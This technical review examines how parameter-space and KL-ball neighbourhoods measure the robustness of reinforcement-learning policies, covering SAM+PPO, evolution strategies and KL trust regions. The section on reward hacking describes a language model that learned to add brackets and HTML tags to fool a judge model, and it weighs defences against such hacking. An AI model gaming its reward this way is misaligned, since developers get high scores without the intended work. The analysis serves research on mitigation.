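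Sampling 1,000 updates cannot establish that a policy is safe. Even if none of them causes a collapse, the true collapse rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), which matters in a training run of a million updates.

Rahn and colleagues provide some evidence on whether this fragility is a property of the behaviour or of the particular weights. They trained new networks to copy the actions of TD3 policies, and the copies' average returns closely tracked the originals' on three of the four robots. The left-tail probabilities of copies and originals had a correlation of 0.98 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, but only 0.22 on Walker2D. Fragility therefore seems to have been copied along with the behaviour on HalfCheetah, but on Walker2D it apparently depended on something that copying the actions did not preserve. That could be the weights, but the copies were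 also imperfect and received a different kind of update.

Rahn and colleagues also followed straight lines in parameter space between pairs of TD3 policies. Return almost never collapsed between policies from the same run, even when more than 100,000 updates separated them, but lines between policies from different runs crossed wide regions of low return. They suggested that each run may specialise in one family of behaviours. However, a different ordering of hidden units could also produce these regions, so the lines are weak evidence of how far apart the policies are in behaviour.

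### How small errors become large losses

In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained networks by behaviour cloning, which means copying an expert's actions in recorded states. This setting separates the two links from parameters to return. The imitation loss depends only on the actions the network chooses in the recorded states, so it measures the network link, from parameters to actions. The reward the network earns when it controls the robot also depends on where its actions lead.

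The experiment made copying the expert as easy as possible, with a deterministic expert, deterministic physics and 900 training episodes of up to 1,000 steps each. Even so, on Walker2D the reward could change by more than 50% of its maximum from one update to the next, while the imitation loss fell smoothly and changed by less than 1% of its range.

Block and colleagues then evaluated a grid of about 40,000 policies around a single checkpoint, spaced along two training gradients. At its steepest, return changed by at least 20,000 per unit of parameter distance, compared with about 50 for the loss. The difference in shape is more informative than the ratio of these numbers, because return and loss have different units. The loss was nearly linear across the grid, while the return was jagged at every visible scale.

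If two policies are each within an average distance e of the expert's actions, they are within an average of 2e of each other in the recorded states. Small imitation errors therefore limit how much behaviour can differ between checkpoints, at least in states that the expert visits. A smooth loss alone does not prove that neighbouring policies act alike, because two networks can be equally far from the expert in different directions. Comparing the returns of checkpoints with small errors is close to a test of the expected-KL ball, which for Gaussian policies with a fixed σ limits the average squared distance between mean actions. Policies in a small region of behaviour space can evidently earn very different returns.

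Feedback can magnify an error that looks negligible at each step. Suppose a robot is a distance x from its target, and the next distance is x plus the action. An expert that does nothing stays where it is. Two copies make errors of +0.01x and −0.01x, so they have the same squared imitation loss:

| Policy | Distance multiplied each step by | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | 1 |
| Copy with error +0.01x | 1.01 | about 21,000 |
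| Copy with error −0.01x | 0.99 | about 0.00004 |

If the expert instead shrank the distance by 10% per step, the same errors would change the multiplier from 0.90 to 0.91 or 0.89, and both copies would still reach the target. The damage depends on how strongly the policy and environment together correct deviations.

Block and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In some smooth environments, policy errors of relative size δ can reduce return by an amount that grows exponentially with Hδ, where H is the episode length, even though the imitation loss is at most proportional to Hδ². If rewards are bounded, the loss of return eventually levels off. The trust-region bounds don't help here because the total variation between two deterministic policies is 1 wherever their actions differ at all.

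Exponential growth probably explains only part of the swings on Walker2D. When Block and colleagues trained on simple linear systems that neither amplify nor correct deviations, the reward oscillated only after they added a cliff, a threshold beyond which the reward drops suddenly. A walking robot has such a threshold because it can fall over. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) points out that ending an episode when a humanoid falls makes return discontinuous. This fits Rahn and colleagues' observation that failing policies performed as well as successful ones until a sudden misstep.

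The effect varies between tasks and is hard to predict. It was much milder on two other simulated robots, Ant and Humanoid, even though Humanoid has far more state variables than Walker2D. Block and colleagues also saw it in small language models trained on children's stories. A single update could change a sentence in a generated story from two characters fighting over a ball to the same characters sharing it, and the new sentence then shaped the rest of the text.

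### Attempts to steady the return

If noisy updates keep pushing a policy over cliffs, reducing the noise should help. Block and colleagues tested 278 variations of their training set-up. Changing the architecture or adding standard regularisation did little. Larger batches and a rapidly falling learning rate helped but slowed training. Keeping an exponential moving average of the weights and running the averaged network worked best. For their standard network, this cut the range of rewards during the middle half of training from 0.19 to 0.03 of the expert's average. The final imitation loss, which measures how far the policy's behaviour is from the expert's, stayed at 0.016.

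Rahn and colleagues instead decided whether to accept each update by sampling the returns that could follow the next one. They rejected an update if the average of the worst 10% of these returns had fallen too far. They did not use the left-tail probability as the criterion because a uniformly bad policy has no left tail. After only 40 updates, this procedure had reduced the left-tail probability more than ordinary TD3 did, but it requires many extra trial runs for every proposed update.

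In January 2026, Jabs and colleagues proposed a cheaper method. They replaced PPO's critic (the network that predicts return) with one that predicts the whole distribution of returns from a state, and penalised high kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails. They hoped that avoiding heavy tails caused by the environment would also lead training away from fragile parameters. They compared this with plain PPO and with their own version of Rahn and colleagues' rejection rule:

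| Task | Critic–return correlation under PPO | Spread, PPO | Spread, rejection | Spread, kurtosis penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.49 | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.74 | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 0.50 | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 0.20 | 799 | 643 | 196 |

The spread is the standard deviation of return after one update. The penalty reduced it by about 75% on Hopper and Walker2D but increased it by 56% on HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues explain the exception by arguing that PPO's critic needed less correction on HalfCheetah because it tracked actual returns best there. Four tasks are limited evidence for this explanation, and the correlation between predicted and actual returns is nearly the same on Ant and Hopper, yet the penalty worked far better on Hopper. The hypothesis is also about whether the variances of the critic's predictions and of the returns rise and fall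 together, but the reported correlations compare the predictions and returns themselves.

It is also unclear how the penalty works. As printed, it depends on the state but not on the action, so it drops out of the expected policy gradient because ∇log π averages to zero over actions. The penalty should therefore not steer the policy away from heavy-tailed states on average, though it could still affect training through sampling noise or PPO's clipping.

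### Which link makes the difference?

Block and colleagues' results point to the environment link, but Nisioti and colleagues showed in October 2026 that the network link matters too. They measured neighbourhood width, the relative perturbation at which half of the perturbed policies no longer solve the task, on four simple tasks such as CartPole and a grid world. Evolution strategies, which train by testing randomly perturbed copies of a network, produced neighbourhoods 3.9 times as wide as PPO's in the median setting.

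They then tried a measure that needs no new trial runs of the perturbed policies. They perturbed each weight matrix by 10% of its norm and counted how often the policy's preferred action changed across 512 recorded states. Ranking the policies by this count gave nearly the same order as ranking them by neighbourhood width (rank correlation 0.91). Much of the difference in robustness between training methods therefore seems to come from how much the same relative perturbation changes behaviour. This is compatible with the finding of Block and colleagues, who compared neighbouring checkpoints of one network. The checkpoints' actions were already nearly the same, so most of the difference in return had to come from the environment.

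Nisioti and colleagues also checked whether PPO's policies are especially fragile in the directions that training takes. In the median setting, moving a policy along the path to the next task's solution ruined it at the same distance as moving it in a random direction. Return could still drop sharply along the gradient, because the path was the net result of more than a thousand updates and may not point along the gradient at its start.

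Results for Kinetix, a set of physics puzzles, show that how robust a method looks can depend heavily on whether the noise is scaled to the policy's weights. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 to every weight made 23% of perturbed evolution-strategy (ES) policies and 20% of perturbed PPO policies lose a level they had solved, so the two methods look about equally robust. But the ES weights were about 26 times as large, so the same noise was about 1% of a typical ES weight and 33% of a typical PPO weight. PPO would look far more robust if the noise were scaled to the weights.

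Recording each perturbed policy's KL divergence as well as its return would show directly how much each link contributes. This would be simple for Sullivan and colleagues' PPO policies, which output probabilities. Rahn and colleagues and Block and colleagues tested deterministic policies, whose KL divergence is finite only if noise is added to their actions. The same failing policy could therefore be within a KL limit of 0.01 or far outside it, depending on how much noise is added.

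## When does a Euclidean ball mislead, and when is it the right choice?

A Euclidean ball is the right neighbourhood when the expected disturbance acts on the stored weights, as noise, rounding and further training do. It can mislead when used to measure robustness to other things, such as disturbed actions, a changed environment or an inaccurate reward. Some recent papers argue that a policy whose return is flat in parameter space will also withstand these other disturbances. Their experiments give this claim some support, but its proof contains a mistake.

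### From flat returns to robust actions

Lee and Yoon make the argument with two definitions. A maximum θ* is E-flat if no parameter change of length up to E alters the return, and some longer change lowers it. A policy is Δ-action robust if the return stays the same when an adversary adds a shift of length up to Δ to the action at every step, and some longer shift lowers it. Their main proposition relates the two radii:

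$$\Delta^* \le \|\mathbf{J}\|\,E + O(E^2)$$

The bold **J** (not the return J) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the mean action with respect to the parameters. Its norm ‖**J**‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

The proof assumes a Gaussian policy with fixed covariance. A parameter change ε moves the mean action by about **J**ε, which has length at most ‖**J**‖E. Moving the mean of a Gaussian is equivalent to adding the same shift to every action drawn from it. Flatness means the parameter change doesn't alter the return, so the matching action shift doesn't either. Lee and Yoon conclude that every shift of length up to ‖**J**‖E is harmless.

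That conclusion doesn't follow. This objection comes from rechecking the proof, not from published criticism. The Jacobian turns the ball of parameter changes into an ellipsoid of action shifts, and ‖**J**‖E is the length of the ellipsoid's longest semi-axis. Flatness guarantees safety only for shifts inside the ellipsoid, so the radius of the largest ball of shifts certain to be safe is the length of the shortest semi-axis.

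Take a policy with two actions, two parameters and **J** = diag(1, 0.01), and let E be 0.1. Parameter changes in the ball can shift the first mean action by up to 0.1 but the second by only 0.001. Suppose that the return doesn't depend on the first action, and that shifting the second by y lowers the return by 10,000y². No parameter change in the ball lowers the return by more than 0.01, so the return looks almost flat. The proof would imply that action shifts of up to 0.1 are safe, but a shift of 0.1 in the second action lowers the return by 100.

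This example allows a small loss inside the ball because exact flatness is almost impossible. In a one-step task with bounded rewards, averaging over Gaussian actions makes the return an analytic function of the mean action, and an analytic function that is constant throughout a small ball is constant everywhere. If the parameters can move the mean in every direction, a maximum can be exactly flat only if the mean action doesn't affect the return at all.

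Read literally, the proposition gives an upper bound on Δ*, but a robustness guarantee needs a lower bound, because an upper bound allows Δ* to be close to zero. This matters for Lee and Yoon's practical advice to keep the Jacobian small through weight decay, gradient clipping and bounded activation functions. A smaller Jacobian weakens the guarantee, since the parameter ball then covers fewer action shifts. In the extreme case, a network whose parameters had no effect on its actions would be perfectly flat, and we would learn nothing from that about how the return depends on the actions.

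Another gap appears when the task has more than one state, because an adversary can choose a new action shift at every step, while one parameter change determines the shifts in all states together. Suppose a robot's sideways position is the sum of its actions, and its mean action is θs, where the sensor s reads 1 and −1 on alternate steps. Raising θ from 0 to 0.1 pushes the robot right and then left by the same amount, so after 100 steps it ends where it would have without the change. An adversary who adds 0.1 to every action moves it 10 units off course in the same 100 steps. Even using the ellipsoid's shortest semi-axis in each state gives no protection against this.

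Lee and Yoon extend their claim to changes in the environment and the reward, but only informally. A similar difficulty arises here, because a change in the environment may not resemble any change in the policy's actions. For instance, slippery ground can make a robot fall in ways that no shift in its joint torques would reproduce.

### Training policies for flatness

The experiments can still be informative even though the proof fails. Lee and Yoon combined PPO with sharpness-aware minimisation, calling the result SAM+PPO. Each update works as follows:

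1. Run the current policy and estimate the advantages of its actions.
2. Compute the gradient of PPO's loss, the negative of its clipped objective.
3. Move the parameters a distance ρ along this gradient, which is the direction that raises the loss fastest.
4. Compute the gradient again at the perturbed point, return to the original parameters and update them with this second gradient.

SAM+PPO computes both gradients on the same recorded batch, so it never runs the perturbed policy and cannot detect a loss that occurs because that policy visits different states. It trains against the worst value of PPO's surrogate in a small ball, not the worst return.

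The method was sensitive to the radius ρ. On Hopper, Lee and Yoon got the best results with ρ = 0.01, while 0.005 barely improved on PPO and 0.05 made training unstable. For CartPole and a simulated lunar lander they used 0.05. They give no rule for choosing ρ in advance, because a Euclidean radius has no natural scale.

They then added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2 to the trained policies' actions. The table shows the average return without noise, the average return with noise, and the share of the return retained with noise. RARL (robust adversarial reinforcement learning) is an older method that trains the policy against an adversary that disturbs the robot.

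| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4758 → 1469 (31%) | 3217 → 1467 (46%) | 4883 → 607 (12%) |
| RARL | 4996 → 3412 (68%) | 2819 → 1645 (58%) | 4020 → 764 (19%) |
| SAM+PPO | 6523 → 4949 (76%) | 3766 → 2312 (61%) | 5129 → 2033 (40%) |

SAM+PPO also starts from higher returns. On HalfCheetah it beats PPO by 3,480 points under noise, but it already led by 1,765 points without noise. Walker2d is better evidence that SAM+PPO improves robustness, because the two methods start within about 5% of each other and SAM+PPO retains over three times as much of its return under noise.

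The proposition would not explain these results even if it were correct. Noise of 0.2 on each of HalfCheetah's six joints has a typical length of 0.49. If the return were constant within the training radius of 0.008, the formula would cover noise of that length only if ‖**J**‖ were at least 61. Lee and Yoon do not report the Jacobian. The noise is also random and independent at each step, so it tests average robustness to changes in the actions, not worst-case robustness.

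The gains extended to some changes in the robot's body. With a torso 20% heavier, PPO's return on Walker2d fell from 4957 to 782, while SAM+PPO's rose slightly, from 5205 to 5284. RARL's return was almost as stable, falling from 4393 to 4343. With lower friction, PPO lost 49% of its return on Hopper and SAM+PPO lost 22%, but on HalfCheetah neither method's return changed by more than about 1%.

Lee and Yoon also tried SAM with TRPO, and it again helped under action noise. But the mass and friction figures they list for plain TRPO are identical to those for PPO, and most of the SAM figures match as well. Those rows can't count as independent evidence that the benefit carries over to another algorithm.

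To check that SAM had made the return flatter, they measured the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the curvature in the most curved direction:

| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 15,193 | 131 | 7,240 |
| SAM+PPO | 276 | 81 | 272 |

The eigenvalue fell on all three robots, but the sizes of the reductions are hard to interpret because the eigenvalue depends on how the parameters are scaled. Storing every parameter as 7.4 times its value would divide the eigenvalue by 55, as much as it fell on HalfCheetah, without changing any action. Larger reductions also didn't go with larger gains in robustness. On Hopper, the eigenvalue fell by only 38%, yet the loss from a heavier torso disappeared. On HalfCheetah, it fell by 98%, and the corresponding loss fell from 972 points to 352.

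SAM+PPO therefore seems useful for training, at least on these tasks. It is less clear whether flatness causes the robustness, because SAM may also help by finding better behaviour. For example, in a navigation task with a narrow gap between two obstacles, the PPO policy took the shortest route, close to the obstacles, while the SAM+PPO policy kept a wider margin. A measure of behaviour, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, would explain the SAM+PPO robot's safety more directly than the curvature of its return.

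### From flatness to accurate rewards

Some researchers hope that flatness will protect language-model training against errors in the reward. Developers usually train on a proxy reward, which may be a learned model of human preferences, a set of rules or another language model acting as a judge. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the proxy reward without doing what the developers wanted. A common defence is to penalise KL divergence from the initial model, which keeps the policy near responses for which the proxy was accurate. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes penalising the squared length of the return's gradient, which steers training towards flat regions.

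Their theory concerns pairs of responses to the same prompt that lie within a distance δ of each other but whose proxy rewards differ by more than K. If the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, and Lδ is less than K, then the true rewards of each such pair differ by less than K, so the proxy must be wrong about every one of them.

These errors raise the Bradley–Terry loss, which measures how well differences in reward predict which response a person would prefer. With s(x) = 1/(1+e⁻ˣ), the loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

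$$2\,\bigl(s(K) - s(L\delta)\bigr)^2\,\Pr(\text{sharp pair})$$

If K is 2, Lδ is 0.5 and a tenth of the policy's response pairs are sharp, the guaranteed excess loss is 0.013 nats, which is small compared with the 0.69 nats of random guessing. Sharp pairs prove that the proxy is inaccurate, but it can also be inaccurate without them.

To show that flat maxima have few sharp pairs, Ackermann and colleagues reuse Lee and Yoon's step from parameters to actions. They improve the definition of flatness by allowing a loss of up to L̂ inside the ball, and they assume that the parameters can move the mean action in every direction. But they still use ‖**J**‖E as the radius D within which action shifts are safe, so they repeat Lee and Yoon's mistake.

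The new assumption does make the step repairable for any single prompt, because the ellipsoid's shortest semi-axis is then greater than zero and can replace the longest. But the repaired bound is much weaker. With **J** = diag(1, 0.01), E = 0.1 and L̂ = 0.01, its L̂/D term rises from 0.1 to 10. The proof also requires flatness for each prompt, while the definition it starts from can hold on average even if it fails on some prompts.

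Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The theory covers Gaussian policies with continuous actions, whereas language models choose from discrete tokens. It also requires a distance between responses under which the true reward changes gradually. This is doubtful in mathematics, where changing a single digit can make a correct answer wrong.

### Gradient regularisation against a KL penalty

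The method itself does not depend on this theory. Let g₁ be the gradient of the loss at the current weights θ, and g₂ the gradient at θ + εg₁. In Ackermann and colleagues' pseudocode, the update uses

$$g_1 + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g_2 - g_1)$$

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. In the mathematics experiments γ and ε were both 0.001, so the expression reduces to g₂. This is SAM with a perturbation whose length varies with the gradient. Since they clip the perturbing gradient to a length of 10, the perturbation is never longer than 0.01, even in a model with 1.5 billion weights. As in SAM+PPO, they reuse responses from the unperturbed policy.

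The experiments compared gradient regularisation (GR) with a KL penalty and with no penalty, using Qwen2.5 models. AlpacaFarm is a set of general instructions, scored by how often another model prefers the trained model's answer to a reference answer. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, scored by accuracy.

| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
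| AlpacaFarm, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K with rules, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K with rules, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K with a judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K with a judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The last row contains the clearest case of reward hacking. Training without a penalty reduced the larger model's score from 37.5% to 1.9%. The smaller model, trained with the same judge and no penalty, learned to add brackets and new HTML tags that fooled the judge, and the length of its gradient grew as the hacking began.

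GR did best in every row, but the comparison with the KL penalty is fairer on AlpacaFarm, where Ackermann and colleagues tuned its strength. In the mathematics experiments, they took both strengths from the earlier work without tuning them, and GR used a higher learning rate. The KL penalty might have done better there with tuning.

A separate experiment tested the link between flatness and accuracy in a one-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts. The reference point of the KL penalty was reset to the current policy at intervals. After each reset, the gradient first grew and then shrank. As it shrank, so did the largest drop in return over 32 random weight perturbations and the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss. This fits the theory, but all three quantities come from the same training run and could each be following the training cycle without affecting one another. Resetting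 the reference raised this model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% but made no real difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (82.5% without resets, 82.0% with them).

A small gradient is also an imperfect sign of flatness. The gradient is zero at the top of both sharp and broad peaks. It is also small for a policy that almost always gives the same response, because saturation shrinks the gradient whatever the shape of the reward. Penalising the gradient could therefore make a policy's responses less varied without making its reward more accurate.

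### Does reward hacking have to be sharp?

There is no general reason why reward hacks should be sharper than intended behaviour. Suppose a reward model overvalues long answers. A policy that pads every answer will probably keep doing so after a small change to its weights, so its proxy reward will hardly move. A policy that solves hard arithmetic problems honestly may lose a lot of reward after a similarly small change, because one wrong digit makes the answer wrong. In this case the hack is flatter than the intended behaviour. Whether something counts as hacking depends on what the developers wanted, and neither the weights nor the proxy reward contains that information.

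Ackermann and colleagues concede that their method could favour flat but incorrect maxima, which might even cause reward hacking, though they did not see this happen. Their judge experiment suggests that some hacks are sharp, particularly those that exploit odd formatting, but it doesn't show how common sharp hacks are.

Image generation gives further evidence that some are. Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking with adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image fool a classifier. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one model of human preferences, and measured how far a small change to each generated image could lower the score that model gave it. As this sharpness rose during training, the images' scores on two other preference models tended to fall, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. But sharpness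 and these scores may both have changed steadily during training, which would produce a strong correlation even if neither caused the other.

Kim and Sim then trained against damaging perturbations of both the images and the generator's weights. For one existing method, AlignProp, this raised the score on the preference model used in training from 25.1 to 29.6 and improved the scores on the other two. They report that each perturbation helps on its own and that using both helps most. But they correlated quality with sharpness with respect to the image, not the weights. That sharpness is closer to a measure of flatness in behaviour space than in a parameter ball.

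### Does flatness track robustness elsewhere?

In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) tested other measures of a policy's parameters. They trained 50 PPO policies to control two chaotic systems, with ten policies at each of five settings of an entropy bonus, which rewards random behaviour early in training. They then added noise to the policies' observations and recorded how much performance fell.

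On the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection, policies trained with a larger bonus were more robust and had smaller weights. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, which describes unstable flames and fluid films, robustness improved up to an intermediate bonus and then declined, while the weight norms fell and then rose. Because both trends reversed together, this is better evidence of a link between weight norm and robustness than two steady trends would be, but there were only five settings, and the results are plotted without correlation coefficients.

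They also computed the trace of the Fisher information matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, and found larger values in less robust policies. They present it as a possible indicator of flatness, but they did not measure the Hessian of the return. What the trace does measure is how much weight noise changes behaviour. Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ on every weight produces an expected KL divergence of about

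$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta\right] = \tfrac12\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F)$$

Like F, the trace contains no reward information, and it falls when a Gaussian policy's action noise grows. An entropy bonus encourages more action noise, so part of the pattern might come from noisier policies rather than smoother networks.

Image classifiers give a different picture. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* compares networks trained from the same ten starting points with and without common forms of regularisation, including SAM and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). Its main sharpness measures resist the layer-rescaling objection. These are the results for one network on CIFAR-10, where corrupted images have blur, noise and similar defects, and higher values of the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness mean a sharper minimum:

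| Training | Test accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0% | 58.6% | 0.03 | 35 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 66.3% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 68.8% | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 71.4% | 5.6 | 4,971 |

The sharpest network was the most robust, and the flattest was the least robust. SAM, which is designed to find flat minima, made the plain network sharper by both measures. On the larger TinyImageNet dataset, however, SAM alone slightly lowered the Fisher–Rao norm.

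The paper's explanation is that some good functions are inherently sharp. In a toy task, small networks had to separate two rings of points. Moving the rings closer together made the minima sharper, although every network still classified every test point correctly. A policy that must steer precisely through a narrow gap may also be inherently sharp.

Differences in confidence could explain part of the result. The reported accuracies imply that the plain network fitted its training images perfectly, while the network with augmentation and SAM got about 98% of them right. Sharpness computed from the training loss shrinks towards zero as a classifier's confidence in its answers grows, so the plain network may look flat because it is overconfident. Whether or not that is the reason, a low sharpness value does not guarantee robustness to corrupted inputs.

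### Threats that act on the weights

Euclidean flatness remains a valid measure of resistance to weight noise, despite the rescaling symmetry that undermines it as a measure of behaviour. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 to each weight of the earlier two-weight policy, the mean action at s = 1 typically moves by 0.014 when the weights are (1, 1) and by 1 when they are (100, 0.01).

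The two settings define the same policy, so the KL balls around them contain the same policies. No measure that depends only on behaviour can show that the second setting is far more fragile. An engineer who expects errors in the stored weights, for instance from an analogue chip, needs a measure that depends on those weights. The neighbourhood should also match the errors the hardware produces. If errors grow with the size of the weight, it should be an ellipsoid scaled to the weights instead of a ball.

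Rounding weights to low precision also acts on the stored numbers, but the set of possible changes is a box, because rounding to a grid with spacing h moves each weight by at most h/2. With 10,000 weights and a spacing of 0.01, no weight moves by more than 0.005, while the corners of the box are 0.5 from its centre. A ball large enough to contain the box also contains steps that move a single weight by 0.5, which is 100 times further than rounding can move it. The largest ball that fits inside the box has a radius of 0.005 and misses almost every rounding error.

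The two shapes give different worst cases. If g is the gradient of return, the largest first-order drops are

$$\text{box: } \frac{h}{2}\sum_i |g_i|, \qquad \text{ball: } r\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i g_i^2}$$

With r = 0.5, they agree when all 10,000 entries of the gradient are the same size. If the return depends on only one weight, the Euclidean ball overstates the possible drop by a factor of 100.

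The number format determines whether scaling matters for rounding. Rounding to a grid with spacing 0.05 leaves the weights (1, 1) unchanged but turns (100, 0.01) into (100, 0), so the policy outputs zero for every input. Floating-point formats round in proportion to the weight's size. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the error is at most about 0.4% of each weight, so rounding changes the action by at most about 0.8% in both settings. Once the format is fixed, there is usually only one rounded policy to consider, and running it is simpler than analysing a neighbourhood.

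Further training is a harder case because the updates are neither random nor, in general, the worst possible. A Euclidean ball can at least contain the resulting parameters. If every gradient has length at most G, then T steps of plain gradient descent with learning rate η end within a distance ηTG of the start. For example, a thousand steps with a learning rate of 0.001 and gradients clipped to length 1 stay within a radius of 1.

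The worst policy in that ball may be one that no sensible training run would reach. If the next training algorithm is known, sampling its updates, as Rahn and colleagues did, gives a more realistic estimate. A worst-case ball makes more sense when someone else will do the training, perhaps with harmful aims, and the only known limit is how much training they can do. The region also has to be the right shape. The region Adam can reach, for example, is closer to a box, because Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. With a learning rate of one in a million, a thousand steps could move each weight by about 0.001. In a model with 7 billion weights, the corners of that box are a Euclidean distance of about 84 from the starting weights.

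### Evolution strategies

One family of training methods optimises return under weight noise directly. An evolution strategy, in the simplified form now common in machine learning, runs many copies of a policy with Gaussian noise added to their weights and moves towards the copies that did well. It maximises the average

$$J_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim N(0,I)}\left[J(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\right], \qquad \nabla J_\sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[J(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\right]$$

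where σ is now the standard deviation of the weight noise. The second formula needs only the copies' returns, so there is no need to differentiate through the policy or the environment.

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* that this objective favours robust weights. Because σ is fixed, the method cannot protect a sensitive weight by giving it less noise, so it has to find a region where noise does little harm. One of their two-dimensional landscapes had a path that climbed but kept narrowing. Ordinary gradient ascent followed it to the end, but an evolution strategy with σ = 0.12 stopped early because too many of its copies would have landed off the path further along.

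A policy can receive no reward even when the average over its neighbourhood is high. This happened on another landscape, shaped like a doughnut, with high reward on a ring and none in the hole. With σ = 0.16, the evolution strategy settled in the middle of the hole, where most of its perturbed copies landed on the ring. With σ = 0.002, it stopped at the edge of the hole, much as gradient ascent did. Anyone who plans to deploy the unperturbed weights should therefore check their return separately.

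Lehman and colleagues then compared walking policies for a simulated humanoid, each with about 167,000 weights. Policies from an evolution strategy with σ = 0.02 were much more robust to weight noise than policies of similar performance from TRPO or a genetic algorithm. TRPO limits the KL divergence of every update, so small steps in behaviour during training evidently did not lead to weights that tolerated noise. The genetic algorithm is a useful control because it perturbs weights in the same way but does not optimise the average return of the perturbed copies.

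*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) disputes how different evolution strategies is from finite-difference methods, which estimate a gradient by testing small changes. It argues that the two come to follow the same direction as the number of parameters grows. If σ is small, that direction is close to the ordinary gradient of return. Evolution strategies could still favour robust weights when σ is large. As with any average over random noise, the preference for flatness grows with σ² times the total curvature, so it can add up over many weights even when σ is tiny. The humanoid policies suggest that this effect can matter at 167,000 weights, where noise of 0.02 per weight has a typical length of 8.

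With fixed noise, a policy can also become robust without changing its behaviour much by enlarging its weights, which makes the same noise relatively smaller. This may be why the policies that Nisioti and colleagues evolved had such large weights.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, September 2025) applied the method to every weight of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. It used only 30 perturbed copies per update, where earlier work had used 10,000 or more on far smaller networks. Each copy always output its most likely next token, so differences in reward came only from the weights. On Countdown, where the model must write an arithmetic expression that equals a target number, evolution strategies beat two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), on all seven models tested. The accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion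 parameters rose from 10.0% to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% for the best reinforcement learning run.

Qiu and colleagues also report less reward hacking when training models to be concise. They attribute this to optimising a distribution of weights, which they consider harder to hack than a single solution. That explanation works only for hacks that weight noise would disrupt. If almost every perturbed copy exploits the same flaw in the reward, averaging over the copies will reinforce the exploit. Measuring the reward at several noise levels around solutions that do and don't hack the reward would test the explanation.

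## When does a KL ball mislead?

An expected-KL ball can contain dangerous policies, because a policy can reverse its behaviour in a rarely visited state while barely increasing the average KL. The KL divergence also doesn't depend on how different two actions are or how much reward is at stake, so a small ball can exclude harmless changes while including disastrous ones.

### Rarely visited states

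Suppose a driving policy meets black ice on one step in 10,000 and brakes gently there 99% of the time. After an update, it brakes gently only 1% of the time and otherwise brakes hard. The divergence on ice is

$$0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.01} + 0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 4.5 \text{ nats}$$

Reversing the policy's behaviour in a state with a visitation weight of 0.0001 adds only 0.00045 nats to the expected KL, even though the divergence in that state is 4.5 nats. A limit of 0.01 nats therefore allows 22 such reversals.

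While ice stays this rare, the update causes about one extra dangerous action per 10,000 steps. In a colder city where ice covers 5% of steps, it causes about one every 20 steps, and the expected KL is 0.225 nats. If the expected KL in testing is at most ε, and deployment visits no state more than C times as often as testing does, then the expected KL in deployment is at most Cε. Here C is 500, so guaranteeing at most 0.01 nats in the colder city would require a limit of 0.00002 nats in testing.

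The KL divergence estimated from data can be even lower than the true average. A sample of 1,000 recorded states has a 90% chance of containing no ice, in which case the reversal adds nothing to the estimate. If ice appears once, the reversal adds 0.0045 nats, which is still within the limit.

One remedy is to limit the largest KL in any state. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that limiting the total KL of a language model's response, however tightly, does not limit this maximum. In the proof, the policies differ by 1 nat in one context (the prompt and the text so far), which occurs with probability p, and agree everywhere else. The total KL is then p nats, which can be as small as we like while the maximum stays at 1 nat.

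Their training method therefore discards any response in which a single token exceeds the limit. But discarding a response doesn't change either policy, and the method checks only contexts that appear in the batch, so the true maximum can still be far above the limit.

A maximum-KL ball can also be too strict. The cart's harmless change in the ditch has a divergence of 0.43 nats, so a limit of 0.01 nats in every state would exclude it.

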